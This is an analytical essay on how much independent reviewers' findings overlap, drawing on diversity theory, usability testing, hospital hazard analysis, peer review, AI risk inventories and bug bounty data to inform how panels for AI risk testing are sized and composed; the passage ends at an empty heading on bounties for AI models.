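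Thompson, a mathematician, found an error in the theorem as stated. A solver might move between two equally good solutions, which invalidates the proof. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes the error, but Thompson considers the corrected theorem trivial and useless for hiring, because no employer chooses between 50 copies of one applicant and a group that includes everyone.

Hong and Page had said in their paper that the identical copies result from simplifying the mathematics, and that in a more general version the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical. This partly answers the complaint about copies. It doesn't address the third assumption, that somebody can always make progress where the others are stuck, which is the most worrying one for a panel of reviewers. Under that assumption, the population has no blind spots, and a large enough random group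 will find everything. Someone choosing reviewers for an AI system can't assume that the people available have no shared blind spots.

In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) argues that the theorem really depends on having someone who can improve matters where the others fail. He also proves a rival theorem, without copies of the same problem solver, in which ability trumps diversity. Neither theorem seems able to settle how to choose a panel, since the assumptions largely determine whether ability or diversity wins.

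Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which is more informative. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and kept moving ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. With step sizes of up to 20, ten randomly chosen solvers working together reached an average value of 96.1, while the ten solvers that did best alone reached 93.5 as a group.

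Thompson reproduced this result but disagreed about the cause. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists of steps position by position. When Thompson assembled groups with maximum diversity on this measure, they did worse than a typical random group. Thompson concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

Romaniega says that later defenders of Hong and Page, including Kuehn and Singer, have concentrated on the simulation. Thompson's own data can be used to defend it. The diversity measure counts the step-size lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although two solvers with these lists get stuck at the same points. Ten solvers could get a perfect diversity score while using only ten of the 20 step sizes, so poor performance by groups with perfect scores is little evidence about the effect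 of variety that matters.

Thompson prints one group of each type. The ten best solvers use only ten different step sizes between them, and three of the solvers use the same three step sizes in a different order. The ten random solvers use 19. The best group therefore gets stuck at any point higher than ten particular points ahead of it, which is about one point in 11. The random group gets stuck only at points higher than 19 particular points ahead, or about one in 20. Hong and Page got this variety by choosing solvers at random, but the random group did better because its members got stuck in different places.

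The simulation's conditions still favour the random group. In a representative run with step sizes of up to 12, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing solvers at random lost very little ability. The landscape was also completely random. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) explains that random groups tend to be more varied than expert groups when the landscape is rugged enough and there are many possible ways to search it. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

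Hong and Page still make a modest but useful point, that picking the best individuals isn't the right rule for every kind of team. The philosopher Mayo-Wilson compares this with choosing a relay team, where the rule does work and a coach should take the fastest runners. Each runner's speed counts in full whoever else is on the team. But a reviewer who finds 21 problems adds nothing if the others have already found them all.

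Small experiments with people have had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study in which diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. Neither task resembles a search for many separate problems, where a panel can keep every correct answer.

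*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) uses a simpler model that avoids the copies and is closer to a panel's situation. There are 20 possible skills, and each problem can be solved with only some of them. Suppose two people each have two skills, and each skill works half the time when it applies. On a problem that only one of the 20 skills can solve, the pair succeeds 7.5% of the time on average if they have the same two skills, and 10% of the time if they share none.

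Two people with different skills that work only 40% of the time succeed on 8% of these hard problems, still slightly more than the more able pair with identical skills. On problems that any skill can solve, the more able pair succeeds more often, 94% of the time compared with 87%. In this example, ability matters more for easy problems and variety matters more for hard ones. The hard case fits the search for rare AI risks, where perhaps only one line of questioning would expose the problem. However, the model assumes that every skill is equally likely to be the useful one.

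### Which differences matter

Variety helps a panel find more problems when its reviewers are likely to miss different ones. In the formula for mixed pairs, the benefit comes entirely from the differences between m_A and m_B on individual problems. Two reviewers may differ in age, nationality and profession and still miss the same problems, for instance because both learned to attack chatbots from the same online guide. If one security tester reads code and another tries to trick the chatbot, they may miss quite different problems even if they are the same age and come from the same town.

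Hong and Page distinguish *identity diversity*, which covers characteristics such as ethnicity, training and expertise, from *functional diversity*, which covers differences in how people represent and try to solve problems. Their results concern only functional diversity. They think identity often influences how people approach problems, but experiments would have to test whether it does so in AI testing. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people reach unjustified conclusions when they treat different kinds of diversity as one. For example, fairness can be a good reason for a company to want its panel to resemble its users, even if the panel finds no more problems.

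Training can also remove useful differences between reviewers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Suppose the hospital gives its two pharmacists and two security testers the same checklist, and each of them then finds 45% of the medical problems and 5% of the security problems. Each reviewer now finds 25 problems instead of 21, but the panel finds 55 instead of 65. A checklist that covered both kinds of problem well could make up for the lost variety.

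An organiser can look for useful differences between reviewers by planting several kinds of problem and comparing who misses what. Rough categories may be enough. In the railway data, Littlewood and colleagues estimated that a checker and a tester would together miss 18.8% of the faults when they grouped the faults into two broad types, and 18.9% when they used all 16 faults separately. For two checkers, the estimates were 20.7% with the broad types and 24.4% with the separate faults, because the broad types ignored the hard faults within each type that both checkers would tend to miss. Organisers can plant only the kinds of problem they already know about, so this method won't reveal a blind spot they share with their reviewers.

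## Do independent reviewers of the same thing report the same problems?

Even reviewers with similar training tend to find different problems. When researchers give several of them the same product, process or paper, their lists usually share fewer than half of the combined findings. Usability researchers call this the *evaluator effect*, and studies have found a very similar pattern among hospital safety teams and scientific peer reviewers.

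*The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) describes four evaluators who watched the same videotapes of four people using a program. Just 20% of the 93 problems were noticed by all four evaluators, while 46% were noticed by only one. The evaluators also could not agree on the ten most severe problems. Since they had all watched the same tapes, these differences came from the evaluators and not from what happened to the users.

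These figures imply that the average evaluator found about half of the problems on the combined list. If every problem had been equally easy to notice, at most about 9% would have appeared on all four lists and at most about 35% on just one. Both actual percentages were higher, as they were in Law and Hvannberg's study.

Each person's share of the known problems looks even smaller when more people add to the list. In an experiment from *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, 44 practitioners and graduate students watched the same ten-minute recording, and each found 22% of the problems on average. They weren't necessarily worse than the earlier four, because the average share depends partly on the number of evaluators. Sauro points out in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* that a lone evaluator finds 100% of the known problems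 by definition, and two evaluators can't average less than 50%. Sauro therefore recommends comparing studies by the overlap between evaluators' findings.

Sauro collected 33 overlap figures from usability research, with a median of 27% and a range from 4% to 75%. In ten of them, the evaluators all watched the same users, as Jacobsen's did, and the median is about 50%. (Sauro counts nine such entries and gives a median of 59%.) In the other 23, the evaluators did not all watch the same users, and the median is 17%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to AI testing, where each reviewer usually writes their own prompts and so sees different behaviour. All these figures also depend on how people matched the problems, and only one of the studies defined when two reports describe the same problem.

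The lowest figure, 4%, comes from the first of Rolf Molich's Comparative Usability Evaluations, in which teams test the same product independently. Four teams examined a desktop calendar program and, by Sauro's count, reported 162 problems, only one of which was reported by all four. One pair of teams shared two problems out of 100. Critics objected that the teams had chosen their own methods, tasks and test users, so the cause of the differences was unclear. Molich saw this variation as part of the point, since professionals don't agree on how to look for usability problems. Later rounds were more controlled, for example by giving teams the same tasks or videos, but the teams still differed. In the fourth round, the average overlap was 17% among teams that ran tests with users and 10.5% among teams that inspected the design themselves.

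A stricter procedure doesn't seem to solve this. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* reviews 11 studies of three methods, including the cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators follow a strict set of steps. No method was consistently better than the others, and both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, on simple and complex systems alike. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the disagreement to vagueness about what users are trying to do, how to carry out the evaluation and what counts as a problem. Clearer instructions might help, but they don't expect these to remove the effect, and their simplest advice is to use several evaluators.

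### Two teams, one process

Usability evaluators can often watch something go wrong, but people assessing a new AI system also have to imagine failures that haven't happened yet. Hospitals have a standard method for this called *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). A team maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to catch in time, and multiplies the three scores to set priorities.

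Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate that a typical analysis takes 96 hours of staff time, so hospitals have little reason to do one twice. Still, a few researchers have had two teams analyse the same process. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, followed up on two teams, from large teaching hospitals in one English health trust, that had separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, worked with a London service for people who take the blood thinner warfarin. One group used a form of FMEA, and the other used a quicker brainstorming technique built on "what if" questions. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve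 medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists at one Sri Lankan hospital analyse how they dispense medicines.

| Process | First team's list | Second team's list | On both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, England | about 50 | about 50 | 17 | about 20% |
| Warfarin service, London | 61 | 72 | 16 or 17 | about 14% |
| Dispensing, Sri Lanka | 34 | 32 | 24 | 57% |

Westgard reports that the antibiotic teams also differed in the causes they named and the changes they recommended. They named 21 and 32 causes, with ten in common, and made 26 and 39 recommendations, with nine in common. They agreed on none of the five most important failures, and one team's total risk score was nearly four times the other's. A hospital that used only one team would have spent its money on different repairs depending on which team it used.

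In London, the two groups of five had the same mix of professions, the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service. The 14% overlap counts only full matches. Potts and colleagues also recorded partial matches, such as one group's "unaware of patient transport needs" and the other's broader entry about patients' special requirements. Including these raises the overlap to between 27% and 29%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the method, and the brainstorming group had two hours while the FMEA group had six. But both methods are meant to search systematically, and both were applied to the same service.

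Two lists can differ widely and still leave out the same problems. Shebl and colleagues searched three years of incident reports at the two English hospitals and found 22 within the scope of the analysis. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, in which the patient doesn't get the antibiotic. Staff reported this failure most often, but neither team had listed it.

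Similarly, both London groups' lists barely mentioned communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations and interviews had identified as a key source of danger. A plausible explanation is that both groups worked from the same diagram, which showed only the steps under the service's direct control. Neither group mentioned needle safety either, although staff take blood at every visit. A third group with that diagram would probably have left out the same risks.

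The Sri Lankan study is the exception, with both teams finding 24 of the 42 failures on its merged list. The paper reports even higher agreement, 69 of 90 failures, because it counts each team's entries before merging duplicates. The team members worked in the same pharmacy and had attended the same safety workshop a few months earlier, and the same researcher facilitated every meeting of both teams. The agreement could come from this shared experience or from the facilitator unintentionally passing ideas between the teams. The teams agreed much less about priorities. On a scale that runs to 100, one team scored the risk of a pharmacist copying the wrong dose onto a label at 36, and the other scored it at 6.

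### What peer reviewers notice

Peer review provides much more evidence, because journals and conferences routinely ask several experts to criticise the same paper. Fiske and Fogg (1990) found that two independent reviews of a paper typically had no criticisms in common.

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on a larger scale, with reviews of 3,096 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and 1,709 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference. An automated system extracted and matched each reviewer's points. On average, a second reviewer also raised 29% of the first reviewer's points at the journals and 35% at the conference. These figures are not directly comparable with those from usability testing, most of which are lower, because they divide the shared points by one reviewer's list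 instead of the combined list. For two lists of equal length, they correspond to an overlap of about 17% and 21%.

Reviewers agreed more about bad papers. At the conference, the second reviewer repeated 44% of the first one's points on rejected papers, but only 24% on papers in the top 5% of those accepted. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws. If the same is true of AI systems, reviewers will look interchangeable early in testing, when a system still has glaring faults. Once the developers have fixed those, reviewers' lists should overlap less, and a panel sized from the early results would be too small.

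Liang and colleagues also had GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than today's, review the same papers. A given human reviewer had raised 31% of GPT-4's points at the journals and 39% at the conference, slightly more than the overlap between two human reviewers. But GPT-4 and the humans concentrated on different things. GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as people did, and on its novelty less than a tenth as often. Human reviewers were nearly seven times as likely to ask for experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. An average overlap figure doesn't show whether two reviewers differ at random or consistently, and an editor can use only consistent differences to decide which reviewer to add.

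None of these comparisons can count the faults that every reviewer missed. Schroter and colleagues (2008) could count them because they had planted the faults themselves. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts that they inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and the average reviewer spotted 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier experiment in which Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

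At that rate each reviewer has roughly a 30% chance of catching a given major error. Three reviewers would together catch about six of the nine if the errors were all equally hard to spot, and fewer if some were harder than others. The papers reported randomised trials of treatments, which have well-known rules, so the reviewers had a fairly clear idea of what to check. Reviewers of AI systems often have less guidance on what to look for.

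### Lists and verdicts

As well as listing faults, reviewers recommend accepting or rejecting a paper, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent those decisions are. Its 2014 chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions to two separate committees and reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference and analysed 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

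The two committees reached different verdicts on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have differed on only 35%. In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted, both accepted 99, or 33%.

This overlap is higher than most pairs of reviewers reach when they list problems, yet it is much more worrying. If one reviewer reports a faulty calculation and another reports a missing control group, both can be right, and the editor can pass both points on to the author. But a conference must either accept a paper or reject it. When the committees disagree, at least one has made the wrong decision or the paper could reasonably have gone either way. In both cases, whether the paper is accepted depends on which committee happened to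 get it. A third committee would help only by adding another vote.

The less two reviewers' lists of problems overlap, the more the second reviewer adds. If the lists are equally long, the second reviewer adds nothing at an overlap of 100%, but lengthens the first list by 57% at an overlap of 27% and by 71% at 17%. Low overlap also means that each reviewer working alone misses much of what others can find.

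*A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, by the philosopher Carole Lee, argues that low agreement between expert reviewers need not be damning, because experts can have legitimate reasons to differ. The blog post *peer review agreement*, which discusses Lee's paper, adds that editors would have little reason to invite several reviewers if they expected them to agree. This is a good argument about the contents of reviews, but a weaker defence of the final decision, because the author deserves an answer that doesn't depend on luck, even if the editor wants varied advice.

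The two NeurIPS committees probably disagreed mostly because they weighed papers' strengths and weaknesses differently, so combining their lists of faults would probably not have settled most of the disagreements. NeurIPS planned to accept any paper that either committee had recommended unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. The committees split on 203 papers, and the conference rejected only four of those because of such a flaw. In two more cases the committees argued about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite conclusions even though each was unanimous.

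Reviewers tend to agree least about what belongs at the top of the ranking. The NeurIPS committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and agreed on three. The antibiotic teams shared none of their top five failures, and no problem appeared in every usability evaluator's top ten. In London, the FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 hazards, and the other group had no full match for any of them. This disagreement matters because organisations usually act on the top of the list first. A company that asks each reviewer for only their three worst findings will get the least repeatable part of their work.

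NeurIPS reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns, which is closer to looking for AI risks than anything else in the experiment. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three, or 7% of all those flagged. Chance alone would have produced less than one match. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty about what deserves a flag. A flag only sends a paper to a specialist for another look, so the conference could reasonably pool both committees' flags. That would have sent the specialists 42 papers, about twice as many as either committee did alone, and they could then have dismissed the false alarms.

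### Are the lone findings worth having?

The extra findings are a gain only if they are real and matter. Competent reviewers might all find the important problems, and the problems that only one of them reports might be mistakes or trivia. The evidence partly supports this. When Jacobsen and colleagues looked only at severe problems, the share that all four evaluators found rose from 20% to 41%, and the share that only one found fell from 46% to 22%. The 44 evaluators who watched the ten-minute recording each found 34% of the severe problems, compared with 22% of all problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen's complaint that vague criteria let evaluators report anything as a problem also lends this view some support.

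Mistakes alone can't explain the low overlap, though, unless reviewers are wrong most of the time. Suppose two reviewers find exactly the same real problems, and everything else on their lists is a false alarm. Then 57% of each list would have to be false alarms to produce an overlap of 27%, and 71% to produce an overlap of 17%. Some reviewers may be wrong that often, but the AI bug hunters that Paina and colleagues tested were not, since judges upheld most of their unmatched reports.

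The planted errors make the same point from the other side. If two reviewers each have a chance p of catching any given error, and all the errors are equally hard, their expected overlap is about

p / (2 − p).

If p is 0.29, as in the *BMJ* experiment, the overlap is 17%. Two reviewers who reported only real major errors would therefore overlap about as much as the typical pair in the usability studies where people didn't watch the same users. The overlap would be higher if some errors were easier to find than others, and lower if the reviewers also reported false alarms. But reviewers who each catch less than a third of the errors will produce different lists even if every error they report is real.

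There is slightly more support for the charge that problems reported by only one reviewer are trivial, but not enough to justify discarding them. Keeping only the problems that at least two evaluators reported would have lost 22% of the severe problems in Jacobsen's study. Each evaluator in that study chose the ten worst problems from the combined list, and could include ones they had missed themselves. Eleven problems were on more than one evaluator's top ten, and four of those had originally been detected by only one or two evaluators. In London, the top-rated hazards that only the FMEA group thought of included writing down the wrong dose and giving patients the wrong documents. The group may have overrated its own ideas, but mistakes with the dose of a blood thinner are not trivial.

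Liang and colleagues provide a partial check on points that only one reviewer made, by comparing them with GPT-4's reviews of the same papers. At the journals, GPT-4 independently raised 11% of these points, 21% of those that two human reviewers had made, and 32% of those that three or more had made. Points made by one reviewer therefore have less support, but at least some are more than personal quirks, since GPT-4 raised them too. Generic complaints that would fit any paper can explain few of these matches. When the researchers swapped GPT-4's reviews between similar papers in the same journal, the share of its points that matched a human reviewer's fell from 31% to 0.4%.

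A sensible panel would therefore treat a problem that only one reviewer reports as unconfirmed and check it. Checking a chatbot's failure may be easy, because someone can run the prompt again. When a team has only imagined a failure, there may be nothing to rerun, so the panel has to ask its other members whether they find it credible now that they have seen it.

### How much do lists of AI risks overlap?

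Companies rarely publish the separate findings of several independent panels that examined the same AI system. The closest substitute is probably the general lists of AI risks that researchers, governments and companies have written in recent years. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 74 such documents and sorts their contents into seven broad domains and 24 narrower topics, such as privacy leaks, fraud, loss of human control over decisions and environmental harm.

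The average document covered eight of the 24 topics, and the range was one to 20. If each document had covered eight topics picked at random, any two documents would share between two and three topics on average, or 20% of the topics that either one covered. The true overlap is probably higher because some topics are much more popular than others. More than three-quarters of the documents discussed AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, and about as many discussed social, economic or environmental harm.

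This overlap is in topics, where reviewers agree most easily. Two documents that both mention privacy may describe quite different dangers. Slattery and colleagues give the examples of a model that leaks personal details from its training data and a government that uses AI to watch its citizens.

The documents aren't independent reviews of one object, either. Their authors can read earlier lists and borrow from them, which raises the overlap. Differences in intended scope lower it. Thirteen of the documents are about large language models and four are about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. A list of chatbot risks can reasonably leave out a risk that only robots pose. Slattery and colleagues also did not have two people separately extract and code every risk, so some of the gaps may be coding errors.

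MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the repository's first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, and that the total is now 1,725. The first 43 documents therefore contributed about 18 entries each, and the 31 added since then about 31 each. The total includes the entries from every document, so a risk that 50 documents describe can add 50 entries. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that new risks are being discovered faster, since the newer documents may divide the same risks more finely.

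The share of documents that cover each of the 24 topics is a better guide to what another list would add. Two of the 74 documents discuss the welfare of AI systems, and 7% discuss what might happen when many AI systems interact, such as collusion or a chain of failures. Someone who read ten of the documents at random would almost certainly find unsafe behaviour and economic harm discussed several times. They would have about an even chance of finding the risks from interacting systems, and a one-in-four chance of finding AI welfare.

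## What do bug bounties show about adding more people?

Bug bounties can draw far more people to one target than a usability study can. Anyone may join a public program, most participants (called *hunters*) work separately, and the company keeps a dated record of their reports. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so hunters have a reason to look where others haven't.

Bug bounty records have gaps, though. Someone who searches for a week and finds nothing files no report, so nobody knows how much effort a list of findings took. Reports of a flaw also mostly stop once the company publishes a fix, because anyone who finds it later has little to gain.

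Companies that run bounties, like every panel, have to work out which reports describe the same problem. Intigriti, a platform that hosts bounties for other companies, uses the "same repair" rule from the hospital example (quoted in Barlow, 2025, *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions*). The rule can be hard to apply because, as Pearson and Russchen explain in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, one hunter may describe a flaw in a single sentence and another in a long demonstration with video.

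### Thirty-five programs compared

The programmer Eric Raymond coined the slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look, each bug will be easy for somebody. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on 35 public programs on HackerOne, a large bounty platform, using the date and size of each reward from the platform's launch in December 2013 until early 2016.

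Programs with more hunters had more rewarded bugs, and slightly more of them per hunter. The number of bugs grew as

h^1.10,

where h is the number of hunters. On this curve, a program with ten times as many hunters has 12.6 times as many bugs, or 26% more per hunter.

Individual hunters quickly ran out of finds within a single program. The frequency of a k-th rewarded find by the same hunter in the same program fell roughly as k^(−1.85). This means that for every 100 hunters who made one find, about 28 made a second and only one or two made a tenth. Later finds paid better, but not by enough to make up for their rarity. When Maillart and colleagues followed hunters across all the programs, finds became rare much more slowly, roughly as k^(−1.05), so hunters did better by moving between programs.

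Discoveries also slowed as programs aged, typically peaking within weeks of launch and then falling as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a program gets 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and 16% as many in its hundredth. Some programs didn't follow this pattern. Twitter's discovery rate stayed almost constant, and discoveries at the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

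Maillart and colleagues conclude that bug hunters complement one another, each having skills and ways of thinking that the others lack. Once hunters have found the bugs that suit their skills, they struggle to find more. The paper therefore advises companies to prioritise recruiting newcomers to a program over keeping hunters who have already done well in it. It also criticises Uber for using its bounty to find people to hire, since this could discourage hunters who don't expect a job offer.

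### Would the same program gain from more people?

The discovery curves described earlier can't produce an exponent above 1, because in them each added reviewer contributes, on average, no more than the one before. So either hunters make each other more productive, or the programs differ in ways that lead to both more hunters and more bugs.

The second explanation seems more likely. Suppose 10 hunters find 20 bugs at a small company and 100 hunters find 250 at a big one. These numbers fit the curve almost exactly, but the reason may be that the big company has twelve times as many websites and apps. If the small company's software contains only 30 bugs, another 90 hunters could find at most 10 more. The exponent comes from comparing different programs, so it doesn't show how many bugs one more person would find in any of them.

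The way the paper counts hunters may also produce much of the result. Its data consist of rewards, so people who searched without success presumably don't appear. In that case every hunter in the data has found at least one bug, which almost guarantees an exponent close to 1. A program where 20 of 1,000 people found something would look the same as one that attracted only those 20.

The rapid decline in each hunter's finds is more direct evidence that people run out of things they can discover, but it could also mean that they leave for programs where bounties are easier to earn. Maillart and colleagues show that some do leave. In their simplest regression, each program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing program. In a survey of 245 hunters for *Report 2026* (2026) by YesWeHack, another bounty platform, 42% named recently added targets as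 a major factor in choosing a program, and only 13% named long-established ones. Maillart and colleagues had no data on working time, so they couldn't distinguish a hunter who quit after two finds from one who kept searching for another month and found nothing.

The slowdown over time has the same two possible causes, and later data make it look less general. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, plotted the history of six programs up to January 2019 and found that discovery stayed roughly constant after the initial surge. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because under t^(−0.4) the weekly rate drops by only 24% between week 50 and week 100. Companies also keep adding code that contains new bugs, so steady discovery is weak evidence that the original software had many hard-to-find bugs.

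The advice to favour newcomers needs a similar qualification. Walshe and Simpson report that HackerOne's top 100 users made 40,690 of nearly 72,000 submissions, or 57%, and that the top five made almost 10%. On Bugcrowd, a rival platform, the top ten hunters had contributed to an average of 118 programs each. The most valuable newcomers to a program may therefore be people who have already worked on many others, which supports rotating skilled people between targets more than it supports recruiting beginners.

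Bug bounty programs that anyone can join receive more reports than invitation-only ones. On YesWeHack, public programs make up 9% of programs but receive 35% of reports, more than five times as many per program as invitation-only ones. YesWeHack credits the power of the crowd, but it sells access to that crowd. It also says that many customers go public only once they can handle more reports, so the programs differ in more than the number of hunters. A fairer test would randomly assign different numbers of hunters to similar pieces of software and record how long each person searched.

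### How often do two people find the same flaw?

If bug hunters kept finding the same flaws, adding more hunters would turn up few new ones. Security researchers measure this overlap with the *rediscovery rate*, the share of known flaws that at least two parties found independently. The rate for the hospital's panel of three would be 20%, since two of the ten problems were on more than one list.

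*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) responds to Eric Rescorla's argument that different people rarely find the same flaw independently. If he is right, attackers would probably never have found the flaws that well-meaning researchers report, and publishing them may do more harm than good. Ozment checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to see whether people who shared credit for a flaw had worked separately. At least 14 of the 182 flaws with a named finder had two or three independent finders.

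Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four pieces of software, and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A private group had built the exploits over 14 years and kept the flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of these flaws outsiders had since found and made public.

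| Flaws | Time allowed for a second discovery | Found again |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products (Ozment) | until the fix | 7.7% |
| OpenSSL encryption software (Herr and colleagues) | until the fix | 3.5% |
| Chrome browser (Herr and colleagues) | until the fix | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser (Herr and colleagues) | until the fix | 14.0% |
| Android phone software (Herr and colleagues) | until the fix | 21.9% |
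| Private exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | 90 days | 0.9% |
| Private exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | one year | 5.8% |
| Private exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | up to 14 years | about 40% |

Much of the variation in these rates comes from how long a second finder had to find the same flaw. The clearest example is one collection of private exploits, where the rate ranges from under 1% to about 40% depending on the length of the period. For Microsoft's flaws, the period ended when the flaw was fixed, usually within three months.

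Record-keeping also affects these rates. OpenSSL's low rate rests on two flaws out of 57, and its records credit only one finder of Heartbleed, a flaw that two groups discovered within days of each other. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper overcounted, because it included some cases in which Google's automated testing system, or the same person, reported one Chrome flaw twice. After they corrected the Chrome and Firefox records, both rates fell by about three percentage points.

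Another difference is that the group chose the private exploits for secret use, while people reported the other flaws so that companies could fix them. Ablon and Bogart could see only the rediscoveries that became public. As the blogger hboeck objects, nobody can know how many of these flaws other attackers had found without seeing everything those attackers knew. So the 5.8% is better read as a minimum.

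Ablon and Bogart's own data also contain signs of a higher rate. In an analysis of how long 127 of the exploits stayed secret, they estimate that outsiders exposed a quarter of them within about 18 months, or roughly 17% a year. The 5.8% is a median over one-year periods for a larger set of 192, including some of unknown status. Because estimates within this one study vary so much, the difference between its 5.8% and the 12.7% in Herr and colleagues' data may come more from the methods used than from differences in the flaws.

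An average rate also hides large differences between flaws. About 20% of the rediscovered Chrome flaws had more than one duplicate report. If all Chrome flaws had been equally easy to find and had stayed open equally long, the figure would have been about 6%. For Android, it was about 30%, compared with an expected 12% under the same assumptions. One flaw in the collection had 11 duplicates. Some of this excess probably comes from flaws that took longer to fix, but it also fits the familiar pattern of a few problems that are easy to find and many that are hard.

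Severe flaws may be among the harder ones to find. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that it saw duplicates for 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. Usability studies, by contrast, found that severe problems were easier to find than average. The most severe security flaws may have fewer duplicates because companies fix them faster, which leaves less time for repeat reports, but they may also take more skill to find. A hunter who keeps finding known minor flaws therefore has little reason to assume that others have already found the serious ones.

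In the four pieces of software that Herr and colleagues studied, between 78% and 97% of the flaws had only one recorded finder. If a panel's members all finished searching before anyone compared their lists, so many problems with a single finder would strongly suggest that most problems remained unfound. Here, the high share is weaker evidence that more hunters would keep finding new flaws, because a quick fix removes a flaw before anyone else can report it, and hunters may have been searching different parts of the software.

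### Duplicates, junk and backlogs

Few platforms publish a current duplicate rate. YesWeHack gives 12% for 2025 and calls this exceptionally low for the industry. The figure from Herr and colleagues is similar but not directly comparable, because it counts rediscovered flaws rather than duplicate reports. If 11 more people report the same flaw, YesWeHack counts 11 more duplicates, while the number of rediscovered flaws rises by at most one. Duplicates may become more common as more hunters rely on the same AI tools.

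Bug bounties pay only for results, which changes the calculation of how many people to involve. In Nielsen and Landauer's example, each extra usability reviewer cost $600 whether or not they found anything. A company pays a bounty hunter nothing for finding nothing, and usually nothing for reporting a known flaw. Walshe and Simpson put the average cost of a HackerOne program at about $84,000 a year for 156 valid reports, or about $540 each. The yearly total was more than the first-year cost of one London software engineer but less than that of two.

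A company that runs a bug bounty still has to read what people send. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company has paid for 1,343 flaws out of 7,091 submissions since December 2017, or more than five submissions for every flaw it paid for. The figures don't show how many of the rest were duplicates and how many were wrong.

Prize money can attract worthless reports as well as skilled reviewers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties after a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the number of reports then rose, their quality improved, and the share that turned out to be real flaws passed its 2024 level. Better AI tools may explain some of the improvement, since hunters still used AI to write reports.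 Even so, curl got more good reports without paying for them, so improving a panel does not always require a bigger prize.

Valid reports help only if someone acts on them. According to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026), the number of valid reports awaiting a fix rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, although companies cut the average time to resolve critical findings by 61%. A company with a long backlog would probably gain more from another engineer to fix flaws than from another hundred bug hunters.

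### Bounties for AI models

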